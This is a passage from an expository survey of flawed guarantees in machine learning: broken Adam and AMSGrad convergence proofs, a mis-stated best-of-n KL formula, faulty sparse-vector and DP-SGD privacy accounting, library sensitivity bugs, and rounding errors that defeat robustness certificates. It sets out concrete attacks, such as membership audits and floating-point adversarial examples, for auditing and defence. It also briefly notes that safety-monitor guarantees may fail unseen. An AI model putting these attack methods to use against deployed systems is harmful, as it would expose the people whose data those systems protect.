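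The proof for AMSGrad still contained another mistake from Kingma and Ba's proof for Adam. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) found it in a term that multiplies dₜ² − dₜ₊₁², the progress made in one step, by 1/(1 − β₁,ₜ), where β₁,ₜ is the value of β₁ at step t. Reddi and colleagues had replaced β₁,ₜ with its largest value, β₁. This makes the factor larger, but the term grows only if the progress is positive. In Tran and Le's example, the progress is 0.0013 at the first step and −0.0009 at the second. They found the same mistake in three other papers.

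Tran and Le posted their paper on April 7, 2019, and Reddi and colleagues posted a corrected proof 12 days later. AMSGrad's average regret still goes to zero, but one of the three terms in the bound now has a factor of 1/(1 − β₁)² instead of 1/(2(1 − β₁)), which makes that term 20 times as large when β₁ = 0.9. Anyone who had used the old bound to decide how long to train would have had to redo the calculation.

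Other repairs also went wrong. Sebastian Bock and Josef Goppold had independently found mistakes in Adam's convergence proof while writing their master's theses, according to *An improvement of the convergence proof of the ADAM-Optimizer* (2018). That paper repaired parts of the proof but relied on a conjecture to fill one gap. *On a Conjecture Regarding the Adam Optimizer* (Akrout and Tweed, 2021) showed that the conjecture is false and proved a modified version that can replace it for most common variants of Adam.

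AMSGrad's guarantee also doesn't extend to non-convex losses. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives a simple example in which AMSGrad can converge to a local maximum, a point where the loss is higher than at any nearby point.

### When unmodified Adam converges

Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ and then build a problem on which Adam fails, whereas people who train networks start with a problem and then choose the settings. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* that, for a fixed problem that meets their conditions, Adam converges if β₂ is close enough to 1 and β₁ is below √β₂. It approaches points where the gradient is zero if the batches' gradients all vanish there, and otherwise only gets near such points.

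The two results are compatible. In the three-step example with C = 3 and β₁ = 0, Adam drifts to the right when β₂ is below about 0.47 and to the left when it is higher. With β₂ = 0.999, Adam solves this problem but fails on another with a smaller C.

The convergence theorem is hard to use as a guarantee in practice because its threshold is so strict. According to *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026), the gap between β₂ and 1 must be no larger than a constant times (1 − β₁ⁿ)/n⁵, where n is the number of batches in the dataset. If the constant were 1, a dataset with 1,000 batches would need a β₂ within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. The usual value of 0.999 leaves a gap a trillion times larger than that. Adam may still converge with 0.999, since the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Zhang and colleagues tried 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on two image datasets and found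 small errors for almost every β₁ when β₂ was large.

The paper also claims that Adam can diverge to infinity when β₂ is small. Heilman and Mohanty found gaps in the proof of this claim. Some functions in the paper's example have a jump unless a certain parameter equals 1, and the proof seems to miss some combinations of β₁ and β₂. They suggest a different example that should give the full result. The convergence theorem doesn't depend on the divergence claim.

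Researchers have proved several more results for other kinds of loss. *Convergence of Steepest Descent and Adam under Non-Uniform Smoothness* (2026) gives convergence rates for a version of Adam that doesn't correct for starting its averages at zero, as long as β₁ is at most β₂. *Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) gives the first bound for the original algorithm on losses that can have kinks and several valleys, but leaves open the case of a constant step size. *Optimal higher order convergence rates for the MUON optimizer* (2026) covers Adam near a minimum, without random batches and with settings matched to the curvature of the loss. Heilman and Mohanty also cite a theorem that, on a class of random quadratic problems, Adam finds the true minimum if and only if the data distribution is symmetric.

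None of these theorems restores the original claim, which was supposed to hold for every sequence of convex losses that met its conditions. Anyone citing "the convergence of Adam" now has to say which theorem they mean. For example, *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves different layers of a model at different times and combines them after a crash. The paper argues from "standard Adam assumptions" that this doesn't change the asymptotic convergence rate. That claim depends on a convergence theorem, though the paper's experiments, in which the loss after a restart deviated by at most 0.54%, do not.

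### Why the false theorem did so little harm

Adam became a standard tool despite its false theorem because people had other evidence that it worked. Kingma and Ba tested it on several kinds of network. They also wrote that their convergence analysis didn't apply to nonconvex problems, which include training most neural networks, so even a correct proof would not have covered Adam's main use. ICLR gave Reddi and colleagues a best paper award in 2018 and gave Kingma and Ba its Test of Time award in 2025, and both decisions are reasonable.

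Engineers can also watch the loss during training and change the settings if it stops falling. They may still miss some damage, because a run that ends with a slightly worse model doesn't look like a failure. Reddi and colleagues point to tasks where rare batches have large, informative gradients whose influence on Adam's updates fades too quickly.

A monitor's guarantee is more like the security proof for the encryption method OCB2, which looked fine in ordinary use until someone attacked it. A company doesn't see the harmful transcripts that its monitor misses, so it has no equivalent of a loss curve in which to notice that the theorem is wrong. Adam's success is therefore weak evidence of how much harm a false safety theorem would do.

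### What a count of retractions leaves out

A list of retracted papers would include neither Kingma and Ba's *Adam* nor the AMSGrad paper. *Adam* is still in the literature with its theorem, and Reddi and colleagues replaced their faulty AMSGrad proof without withdrawing the paper. Retraction would have been a poor remedy for either paper, since most of the content in both is sound.

Machine learning conferences also make formal corrections difficult. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and no way to attach an erratum. They cannot force authors to withdraw a paper, and authors rarely do so voluntarily, even when they acknowledge a mistake. Journals can publish corrections and force a retraction.

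Some errors are never described in a published critique. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a new optimizer that seemed to beat a widely used one only because its inventors had tuned the older one badly. The researcher who noticed this reported it only on Twitter, believing that the field wouldn't value a paper about it.

Papers that relied on an error may still contain it after a correction is published. In 2020, OpenAI researchers gave a formula for how much a language model's output changes when it writes n answers and keeps the one with the best score. The formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, was supposed to equal the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Later work showed that the formula is only an upper bound on that divergence.

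The gap can be large. Suppose a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the score always favors the same one. With n = 1,000, the model almost always returns the favored answer, and the KL divergence is about ln 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9. The error is in the theorem's statement, which has an equals sign where it should have "at most". Other studies used the formula to measure how far a model can optimize a score before its answers get worse. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who has reexamined the original studies with the correct value.

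A count of retractions includes an error only if someone notices it, reports it and persuades the authors or a publisher to withdraw the paper, so the retraction rate can be far below the true error rate. As a made-up example, suppose readers notice half of all serious errors and report a fifth of those, and a tenth of the reports lead to a retraction. Only one serious error in 100 would then be counted, and a retraction rate of 0.1% would mean that 10% of papers had a serious error. Some retractions are for plagiarism or fraud, so a useful count would also have to record the reasons, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its three manuscripts.

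### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and about a substantive part of the original paper. The original authors would have a chance to respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues consider it more realistic to correct errors after publication than to catch them all in review, because reviewers have only a few weeks and NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025.

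The award for Reddi and colleagues supports the objection that conferences already accept important refutations, but their paper also offered a new algorithm and dealt with one of the most popular methods in the field. A critique of a lesser-known theorem would have neither advantage, and Schaeffer and colleagues report that reviewers are often indifferent to such work. Critics can publish elsewhere, but with less visibility. One critique in the online journal *Distill* has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence for the proposal is anecdotal.

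Critics might also use the track for petty or hostile attacks, which the review criteria are meant to prevent. Refutations can also be wrong, which is a harder problem. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a team that criticized a defense against manipulated images, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. Corrections to proofs can have errors too, as happened with AMSGrad. But a counterexample to a theorem is usually much easier to check than an experiment. Anyone can verify the three-step cycle for Adam with a calculator, without the authors' code or data.

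Schaeffer and colleagues also propose that reviewers consider how influential the criticized paper is. This would keep the track from filling up with minor corrections, but it could exclude some important safety guarantees. A theorem about a monitor may have few citations even though a company relies on it to decide whether to deploy a model. The track would handle such cases better if reviewers also considered which decisions depend on the result.

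## Differential privacy: wrong proofs, wrong code and wrong accounting

A patient whose record is in a hospital's training data can't see how much the trained model reveals, and has to rely on a guarantee. Differential privacy is the standard guarantee of this kind. A differentially private program adds random noise to its results, so that each possible output is almost as likely without a given person's record as with it. For a program M, any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set A of outputs, the definition requires that

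P(M(D) is in A) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in A) + δ

The number ε limits the privacy loss, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The strictest version of the definition sets δ to zero. Otherwise δ is a small number, often 10⁻⁵, that allows rare outputs to exceed the limit.

Suppose an insurer will raise a patient's premium if a hospital's published results look bad enough, and the chance of this is 1% without the patient's record. If δ = 0, including the record can raise that chance to at most 1.1% when ε is 0.1, and 2.7% when ε is 1. When ε is 5, the formula gives 148%, which is no limit. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the patient is in the data can end up at most 52.5% sure when ε is 0.1, 73% when ε is 1, and 99.3% when ε is 5. The guarantee limits only the effect of including a person's record. If the results show that smokers get more cancer, the insurer can charge a smoker more whether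 or not that smoker was in the data.

The right amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, the most that one person's record can change the true result. A count of patients with diabetes has a sensitivity of 1. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, and sets its scale to sensitivity/ε. Privacy losses add up, so ten counts with an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of 1.

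### The sparse vector technique

An analyst with thousands of questions would soon use up any reasonable ε. The sparse vector technique avoids this when the analyst only needs to know which results exceed a threshold. The program adds noise to the threshold and fresh noise to each answer, and reports only "above" or "below". It stops after c reports of "above". The "below" reports do not add to the privacy loss, however many there are.

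The proof matches each run on D with a run on D′ that gives the same output. If the sensitivity is Δ, the matching run's threshold is Δ higher. No answer is more than Δ higher on D′, so every "below" stays "below". An "above" might change, because its answer can be Δ lower on D′ while the threshold is Δ higher, so the matching run also raises the noise on that answer by 2Δ. The rest of the proof bounds how much less likely the shifted noise can be. With the right noise scales, the threshold shift makes it less likely by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and the shifts for at most c "above" answers together add another factor of at most e^(ε/2).

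In *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, Lyu, Su and Li (2016) compared their own version of the technique with five earlier ones. Four of the five did not meet the privacy guarantees claimed for them.

| Earlier version | Difference from the version by Lyu and colleagues | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Dwork and Roth's textbook, 2014 | Draws new threshold noise after each "above" | ε, as claimed, but with less accurate results |
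| Roth's lecture notes, 2011 | Reports the noisy answer instead of "above" | No finite ε |
| Lee and Clifton, 2014 | Noise on the answers doesn't grow with c | (1 + 6c)/4 times the claimed ε |
| Stoddard and colleagues, 2014 | No noise on the answers, no limit on "above" reports | No finite ε |
| Chen and colleagues, 2015 | Noise on the answers doesn't grow with c, no limit on "above" reports | No finite ε |

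The version by Stoddard and colleagues is the easiest to refute. Suppose the questions are how many people have illness A and how many have illness B, and the threshold is 0. In dataset D one person has B and nobody has A, so the answers are (0, 1). In the neighboring dataset D′ the same person has A instead, so the answers are (1, 0). On D the output is "below, above" whenever the noisy threshold is above 0 and no higher than 1. With a claimed ε of 1, the threshold noise has a scale of 2, and this output has probability ½(1 − e^(−1/2)), or about 20%. On D′ the same output would require a noisy threshold above 1 and no higher than 0, which is impossible, so anyone who sees it knows that the data are not D′. Differential privacy would require 0.20 ≤ e^ε × 0, which is false for every finite ε.

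The faulty proofs handled "below" and "above" reports separately. Even without noise on the answers, raising the threshold in the matching run accounts for all the "below" reports, and lowering it accounts for all the "above" reports. But an output that contains both would need the threshold to be raised and lowered at the same time. In the formulas, the proofs wrongly treated the integral of a product as the product of two integrals.

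Lyu and colleagues consider the error in the lecture notes repairable, because correcting it leaves the main results of the underlying papers intact. The errors in the other three papers are substantive, because these papers claimed better accuracy for a given level of privacy and the correct technique is much less accurate. Lee and Clifton, for example, set c between 50 and 400. A slightly better formula, (1 + 3c)/4, applies to their type of question, but the ε that Lyu and colleagues can guarantee is still 38 to 300 times the claimed one.

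An early critique of these versions, *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (2015), also contained a wrong proof. Lyu and colleagues noticed the error because the same argument would have shown that their own version was not private, although they had proved that it was. Later researchers have built on the corrected version, for example in *Continual Release of Densest Subgraphs* (2025).

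### Noise and sums on real computers

Even the correct proofs assume exact arithmetic with real numbers. Computers usually store such numbers in floating-point format, which keeps only a fixed number of digits, so a noise generator can produce only certain values. Adding these values to a true answer of 0 gives a somewhat different set of possible outputs than adding them to a true answer of 1. An output that belongs to only one of the sets reveals the true answer, just as "below, above" did. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that this can destroy differential privacy, and proposed rounding the noisy result coarsely enough to hide the difference. Floating-point rounding can also invalidate proofs that an image classifier resists small changes to a picture.

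In *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022) found a more basic problem in the sums to which programs add the noise. An 8-bit integer can hold values from 0 to 255, and 255 + 1 wraps around to 0. If each person contributes 0 or 1 to a sum, the sensitivity should be 1, but the 256th person to contribute a 1 changes the stored sum by 255, so the noise is 255 times too small. Libraries use larger integers, but these can also wrap around if the values are large or numerous enough.

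Rounding causes similar errors, which can depend on the order of the data. A 32-bit floating-point number can't represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. Suppose a list contains 8,388,608 twos and 16,777,216 ones. If the ones come first, the computer gets the correct sum of 33,554,432. If the twos come first, they add up to 16,777,216, and adding the ones has no effect. The two sums differ by almost 17 million, although the records are the same and the sensitivity is supposed to be 2. Mironov had suggested Kahan summation, a method that keeps rounding errors from building up, but Casacuberta and colleagues constructed an example in which a single rounding is enough to make it fail.

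Casacuberta and colleagues found that every library they studied underestimated the sensitivity, including those from Google and IBM. In one experiment, they ran a program with a claimed ε of 0.5 on two neighboring datasets and identified the right dataset in all but 3 of 20,000 runs. If both datasets are equally likely, an attacker should be right at most about 62% of the time at that ε. The datasets were contrived, but an attacker who can write queries can use one to turn ordinary data into such a dataset. The researchers therefore see the most immediate danger in systems that let outsiders write their own queries. They also proposed fixes, many of which need only small changes to the code.

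### How an audit refutes a claimed ε

An auditor can test a claimed ε without finding the error first. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) did this in *Debugging Differential Privacy* for Backpropagation Clipping, a new method of training neural networks. The method is a variant of differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which caps the length of each training example's gradient and adds noise to the sum of the gradients in each batch. Its inventors reported 98.9% accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits, with a δ of 10⁻⁵ and an ε of 0.21, about 30 times lower than the state of the art.

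The auditors took a digit image, gave it a wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern to one corner. They trained 100,000 models on the standard dataset and another 100,000 on the same dataset plus this image. Their attack classified a model as trained on the image if its loss on the image was below 2.64. This was the case for 4,922 of the models trained with the image (true positives) and 174 of those trained without it (false positives).

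Differential privacy limits how well any such attack can work. If A is the set of models for which the attacker guesses "seen", the definition says that the true positive rate (TPR) is at most e^ε times the false positive rate (FPR), plus δ. Solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

The observed rates could be partly luck, so the auditors replaced them with Clopper–Pearson bounds, the same kind of exact bound as for the 300 transcripts. The true positive rate was almost certainly above 4.491% and the false positive rate below 0.274%:

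ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274) > 2.79

The real ε was therefore at least 13 times the claimed one, with less than a one in ten billion chance that this conclusion was wrong. Tramèr and colleagues had chosen the image and the cutoff of 2.64 using separate models, which they then discarded. Including those models in the final test would have biased the result, because the chosen image and cutoff might have worked well on them only by chance.

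The error was in the code. The program averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 images, which divided each image's gradient by 4,096 before the program applied the cap. One image could still change the result by the full amount of the cap. But the code calculated the sensitivity as if the division came after the cap, so it set the sensitivity, and therefore the noise, 4,096 times too low. The inventors acknowledged the error and began to correct the noise, but the corrected noise makes the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other programs with very similar mistakes.

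An audit of 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claimed 0.21 with 99% confidence. But a small audit can't show that ε is large. If an attack works perfectly on 1,000 models of each kind, the exact bounds, with joint 95% confidence, are a true positive rate of at least 99.6% and a false positive rate of at most 0.37%. These bounds show only that ε is at least 5.6, and the audit would give the same result even if the program added no noise. A failed attack is even weaker evidence, because a better attack or a different image might have succeeded.

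### Shuffled data and the wrong formula

Researchers can also miscalculate ε for a whole training run. The standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record has a small, independent chance of joining each batch. An attacker then doesn't know which batches contain a given person's record, and this uncertainty lowers ε. Most programs instead shuffle the data and cut them into batches of equal size, which is faster. Abadi and colleagues, who introduced DP-SGD in 2016, stated that they shuffled in practice and assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Many later researchers also shuffled their data but reported the ε for Poisson sampling.

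Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that shuffling can give much weaker privacy than Poisson sampling. They considered one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with δ = 10⁻⁶ and noise whose standard deviation is half the cap on each gradient. In this setting, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling but above 10.99 with shuffling, almost the same as with no shuffling.

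Shuffling is weaker here because the other people's records can reveal which batch contains the target's. Suppose each batch has 100 records, the target's gradient is +1 and everyone else's is −1. Without noise, the target's batch adds up to −98 and every other batch to −100. If a blank record with a gradient of 0 replaces the target's, that batch adds up to −99. An attacker can therefore look for the batch that stands out and check whether its sum is closer to −98 or −99. With Poisson sampling, the other records join each batch independently of the target's, so they don't help an attacker find it.

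This analysis covered a simplified version of DP-SGD and, as *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) points out, only a single pass through the data. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) audited 101 combinations of settings from two papers on private image and language models and found substantial gaps in two-thirds of them.

| Setting | ε for Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling is at least |
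|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues, noise of 0.5 | 1.96 | 10.99 |
| Chua and colleagues, noise of 1.3 | 0.031 | 0.26 |
| Language model, MNLI dataset | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Image model, Places-365 dataset | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| Image model, CIFAR-10 dataset | 6.24 | 6.39 |

For the language model in the table, an ε of 3 would mean that an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a person is in the data could become at most about 95% sure. An ε of 12.73 allows the attacker to become nearly certain.

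These gaps are for a worst-case attacker, who controls the gradients of all the records. Annamalai and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls only the target's gradient, and the ε they measured was below the reported one in every setting. Larger batches also lowered the measured ε. With a reported ε of 1 and an attacker who controls the target's gradient and one other per batch, it fell from 3.46 for batches of 100 to 0.96 for batches of 1,000. So the people in these datasets may face less danger than the table suggests. But differential privacy is supposed to hold against every attacker, and the reported guarantees fail against the worst-case one.

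The gap grows when a program forms the batches first and then shuffles only their order, so the same records always stay together. Annamalai and colleagues found this kind of shuffling in 290 public code files for non-private training, or 2.6% of those they counted. In a private program with a reported ε of 0.1, it raised the measured ε from 0.09 to 1.00.

The theorem for Poisson sampling is correct, but the program doesn't meet the theorem's assumption. One repair is to make the program use Poisson sampling, which the library Opacus offers. But Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, which are awkward for the hardware, and *Scalable DP-SGD* reported no known case of it being used for private training on a massive dataset. The other repair is to analyze shuffling itself. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) does this and derives limits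 that also apply to Poisson sampling, up to constant factors.

### What computer-checked proofs cover

The proof for the sparse vector technique matched each run on one dataset with a run on the other. Computer scientists call this matching a probabilistic coupling, and a program can check it line by line. *Proving Differential Privacy with Shadow Execution* (2019) presents ShadowDP, a tool that verifies the technique this way. The programmer states how far to shift each kind of noise and writes a condition that holds throughout the loop, and the tool checks the rest. According to *Testing Differential Privacy with Dual Interpreters* (2020), Albarghouthi and Hsu built a system in 2017 that finds such proofs fully automatically.

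When a tool that only looks for proofs finds none, the user can't tell whether the algorithm is wrong or the tool is too weak. *CheckDP* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) therefore looks for both a proof and a counterexample, such as the answers (0, 1) and (1, 0) with the output "below, above". It analyzes the program's text, so it can find rare failures that testing might miss even after hundreds of thousands of runs. On standard benchmarks and some newer algorithms, it returned a proof for every correct algorithm and a counterexample for every incorrect one, each within 70 seconds. Stoddard and colleagues could have used such a tool to find their error before publication.

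These checks cover the algorithm, but a library can still implement it badly. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) says that earlier verification work took the basic theory for granted, assumed a perfect source of noise, or had no connection to runnable code. A proof that assumes perfect noise can't detect Mironov's flaw.

To close this gap, de Medeiros and colleagues wrote SampCert, which includes noise generators and more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof. The generators avoid floating-point numbers by drawing whole numbers from discrete versions of the Laplace and Gaussian distributions. Lean checked that the outputs follow these distributions exactly, and that the Gaussian noise provides a variant of differential privacy that limits the average privacy loss. Amazon Web Services uses the generators in its privacy product. The proofs also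 made it safe to optimize the code, and the Gaussian generator is faster than an earlier unverified one.

Users of SampCert still have to trust the source of random bits and the program that converts the Lean code for production. A proof about which numbers a generator produces also doesn't cover how long it takes to produce them. Casacuberta and colleagues cite work by Jin and colleagues, who showed that the running time of existing discrete generators can reveal the noise. The surrounding code also determines how much noise a verified generator adds. If that code sets the sensitivity 4,096 times too low, as in Backpropagation Clipping, the generator will sample correctly from a distribution that is 4,096 times too narrow.

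### Twelve libraries in 2026

Errors in the surrounding code are still common. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-source libraries in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* and found bugs in seven. They count 13 privacy violations, though one of the bugs they describe only made the reported privacy loss too high, which doesn't harm anyone's privacy. They stopped testing each algorithm at the first bug, so there may be more.

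Their method runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighboring dataset, with the same random numbers, and replaces the output of those steps with the recorded values. The rest of the program should now behave identically, so any difference, such as taking another branch, means that private data have leaked into it. The method also compares the inputs to each noise-adding step on the two datasets. For example, a program might double a count of people but declare a sensitivity of 1. If the count is 3 on one dataset and 4 on the other, the inputs are 6 and 8, and the difference of 2 exposes the error.

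Some of the bugs removed the noise entirely. In its linear regression, IBM's library diffprivlib computed a sensitivity from only the lower of a feature's two bounds, when it should have used the larger. For ages between 0 and 100, this gives a sensitivity of 0 instead of 10,000, so the library adds no Laplace noise. MOSTLY AI's program for generating synthetic data could use ε twice on the same column but report it only once. The original research code for an algorithm called JAM had the correct sensitivity of 4, but developers introduced a lower value when they moved the algorithm into a new library.

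Anything the method flags is a concrete mistake in the code, though in rare cases it may be harmless. A clean result doesn't prove the code correct, because it covers only the datasets and branches that the testers tried. Cebere and colleagues found no violations in the parts they tested of five libraries: OpenDP, PipelineDP, JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy and Google's differential privacy library.

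A full proof would be stronger, but Cebere and colleagues report that few developers use formal verification, because they would have to learn an unfamiliar language and rewrite their programs in it. They recommend libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics, which track the sensitivity automatically and let developers combine vetted building blocks. Developers then have less code to get wrong, but the building blocks can also contain errors. OpenDP was among the libraries with the faulty sums in 2022, and Casacuberta and colleagues found the problem while writing mathematical proofs for its components.

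## Certified robustness: proofs that fail in computer arithmetic

Rounding errors, which can undo the noise in privacy software, also affect guarantees about image classifiers. A classifier may label a picture correctly but change the label after the picture is altered too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A robustness certificate rules out adversarial examples near a picture x by guaranteeing that every picture within a given distance r of x gets the same label as x.

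The distance is usually either the largest change to any one pixel value or the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and someone adds 1/255 to 512 of the values in a small color photo. The largest change is about 0.004, and the Euclidean distance is √512/255, or about 0.09.

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, and the label depends on whether the score is positive or negative. The radius is the Euclidean distance from x to the nearest point where the score is zero, which is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. With w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), the score is 10 and the length of w is 5, so the label can't change within a distance of 2.

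### Exact verifiers

Most neural networks alternate linear steps with a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. To certify a picture, a verifier looks for the lowest margin among all pictures within the radius. The margin is the score of the original label minus the highest other score. If the lowest margin is positive, the label can't change.

A quick verifier only works out a range for each quantity in the network. Suppose the input x is between −1 and 1 and the margin is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Each ReLU is between 0 and 1, so the verifier can only conclude that the margin is at least −0.5, which is too low to certify the label. But x and −x can't both be positive, so at least one ReLU is always zero. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, and the label is safe.

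An exact verifier, also called a complete one, keeps splitting the problem like this until it finds either a proof or an adversarial example. Some exact verifiers translate the whole problem for a mixed-integer solver, a general-purpose program for optimization problems with yes-or-no choices. The number of cases can double with every ReLU, so exact verification may take too long for a large network.

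### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. It adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this majority vote, not to the network itself. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, credit the theorem behind the certificate to Cohen and colleagues (2019).

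Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives noisy copies of x the label A with probability at least p. If an attacker shifts the picture by δ, the noisy copies shift too. At any point z, the density of the shifted copies divided by the density of the original ones is

exp[(δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²]

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. In the worst case for the certificate, the network gives the label A exactly where the ratio is lowest, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For A to have probability p before the shift, the boundary must be σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from x, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. A shift of length d brings the center of the noise closer to the boundary by d, and the probability of A becomes

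Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This is above one half, and A still wins the vote, as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). The certified radius is therefore

radius = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Nobody knows the exact probability of A, so p is a lower confidence bound from a sample. Voráček and Hein follow the usual practice of drawing 100,000 noisy copies and allowing a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high. If all the copies get the same label, the exact binomial bound is p = 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ. A million copies with the same label would raise the radius only to about 4.35σ. If p is 0.9, the radius is 1.28σ.

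More noise gives larger radii but makes the photos harder to recognize. Voráček and Hein tested a standard network on 500 CIFAR10 photos. With σ = 0.12, smoothing certified the correct label for 88% of the photos, but for none at a radius of 0.5, because the largest radius it could certify was 3.81 × 0.12, or about 0.46. With σ = 1, it certified the correct label for 52% of the photos, and for 38% at a radius of 0.5.

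Even though the theorem is true, a certificate can be wrong because of the 0.1% allowance or rounding. With 10,000 pictures, the allowance permits an average of about ten bounds on p that are too high, and these errors may occur together if the program uses the same noise for every picture. A bound that is too high doesn't always lead to an adversarial example, because few networks behave like the worst case in the proof. Rounding is harder to limit, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic and the 0.1% doesn't cover rounding errors.

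### Dimming a picture until the verifier errs

Exact verifiers have no sampling error, so every wrong certificate comes from rounding or a bug. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for wrong certificates from MIPVerify, which relies on a mixed-integer solver. They trained one small network on MNIST handwritten digits and another on CIFAR10, and for each network chose 32 test images that MIPVerify had certified.

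They dimmed each picture until MIPVerify could only just certify it, aiming to get within a ten-millionth of the brightness at which certification failed. Then they used MIPVerify to find the picture within the radius that came closest to being labelled differently. Finally, they made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to that picture's pixel values and kept those that lowered the margin.

Jia and Rinard ran each network with five programs that do the same calculation but differ in the order and method of their arithmetic. This gave 320 cases, and in 82 of them (26%) they found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out. The least precise program, a fast method for graphics processors, accounted for 32 of the 82, or half of the 64 cases that used it.

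Another verifier, CROWN, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones. CROWN's bounds are looser than MIPVerify's, and the extra margin happened to cover the rounding errors. But Jia and Rinard could also fool CROWN when they designed the network themselves. Their network compares a fixed score of 0.0000001 with a score that is always zero in exact arithmetic. Rounding can raise the zero above the fixed score, which changes the label. Jia and Rinard found adversarial examples for all five programs.

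### Attacks on ordinary networks and pictures

Zombori and colleagues also fooled an exact verifier, in a paper from about the same time. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) point out that both earlier attacks needed specially made networks or images. They therefore attacked unaltered test images, and some of the networks they attacked had been trained in the ordinary way.

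Their method for neural networks changes an image in tiny steps towards another label until the network's prediction changes. It then measures the distance between the original and changed images and runs the verifier with exactly that radius around the original. A correct verifier would never certify this radius, because the changed image is an adversarial example at that distance.

| Target | Adversarial examples found | Wrongly certified |
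|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN, tiny network for two digits | 2,078 | 53 (2.6%) |
| Mixed-integer solver, ordinary network for ten digits | 9,671 | 1,531 (15.8%) |
| Mixed-integer solver, network restricted to positive weights | 8,406 | 5,108 (60.8%) |

These rates are much higher than a typical user would see, because Jin and colleagues always tested the one radius where even the smallest error matters. If the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.5, an error in the thirteenth decimal place is unlikely to invalidate a certificate for a radius of 0.1.

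Rounding in the distance measurement may also account for some of the wrong certificates. Jin and colleagues tested this on 45 linear classifiers, one for each pair of digits. The attack succeeded on up to 23% of the pictures for a classifier when they measured distances with ordinary arithmetic, but on at most 0.16% when they used an upper limit for the true distance. Any success still refutes a certificate that is supposed to be exact, but the larger figure mostly reflects mismeasured distances. They did not repeat the neural network attacks with the stricter measurement.

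Jin and colleagues also attacked randomized smoothing and reported success rates of up to 21%, far above the 0.1% the method allows. Such an attack is harder to confirm because the label of the changed picture is a majority vote among random samples.

No fixed safety margin is large enough for every network, so both teams reject simple repairs such as certifying a radius of 0.1 and promising only 0.09999. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier that they could still attack after subtracting 0.1 from its certified radius. They propose interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds the limits outward. The program then reports the lower limit of the radius. Their attack on random linear classifiers had succeeded about half the time, but it never succeeded after this change.

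### A classifier that recognizes its own noise

Voráček and Hein built classifiers whose smoothing certificates are wrong by a large factor. They used a flaw similar to one Mironov had found in privacy software, where a rounded sum can reveal which numbers were added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and a pixel's value is 0.824. Adding noise of −0.812 gives 0.012 and adding −0.811 gives 0.013, but no three-digit noise gives 0.0123. If the pixel's value is 0, noise of 0.0123 gives exactly that.

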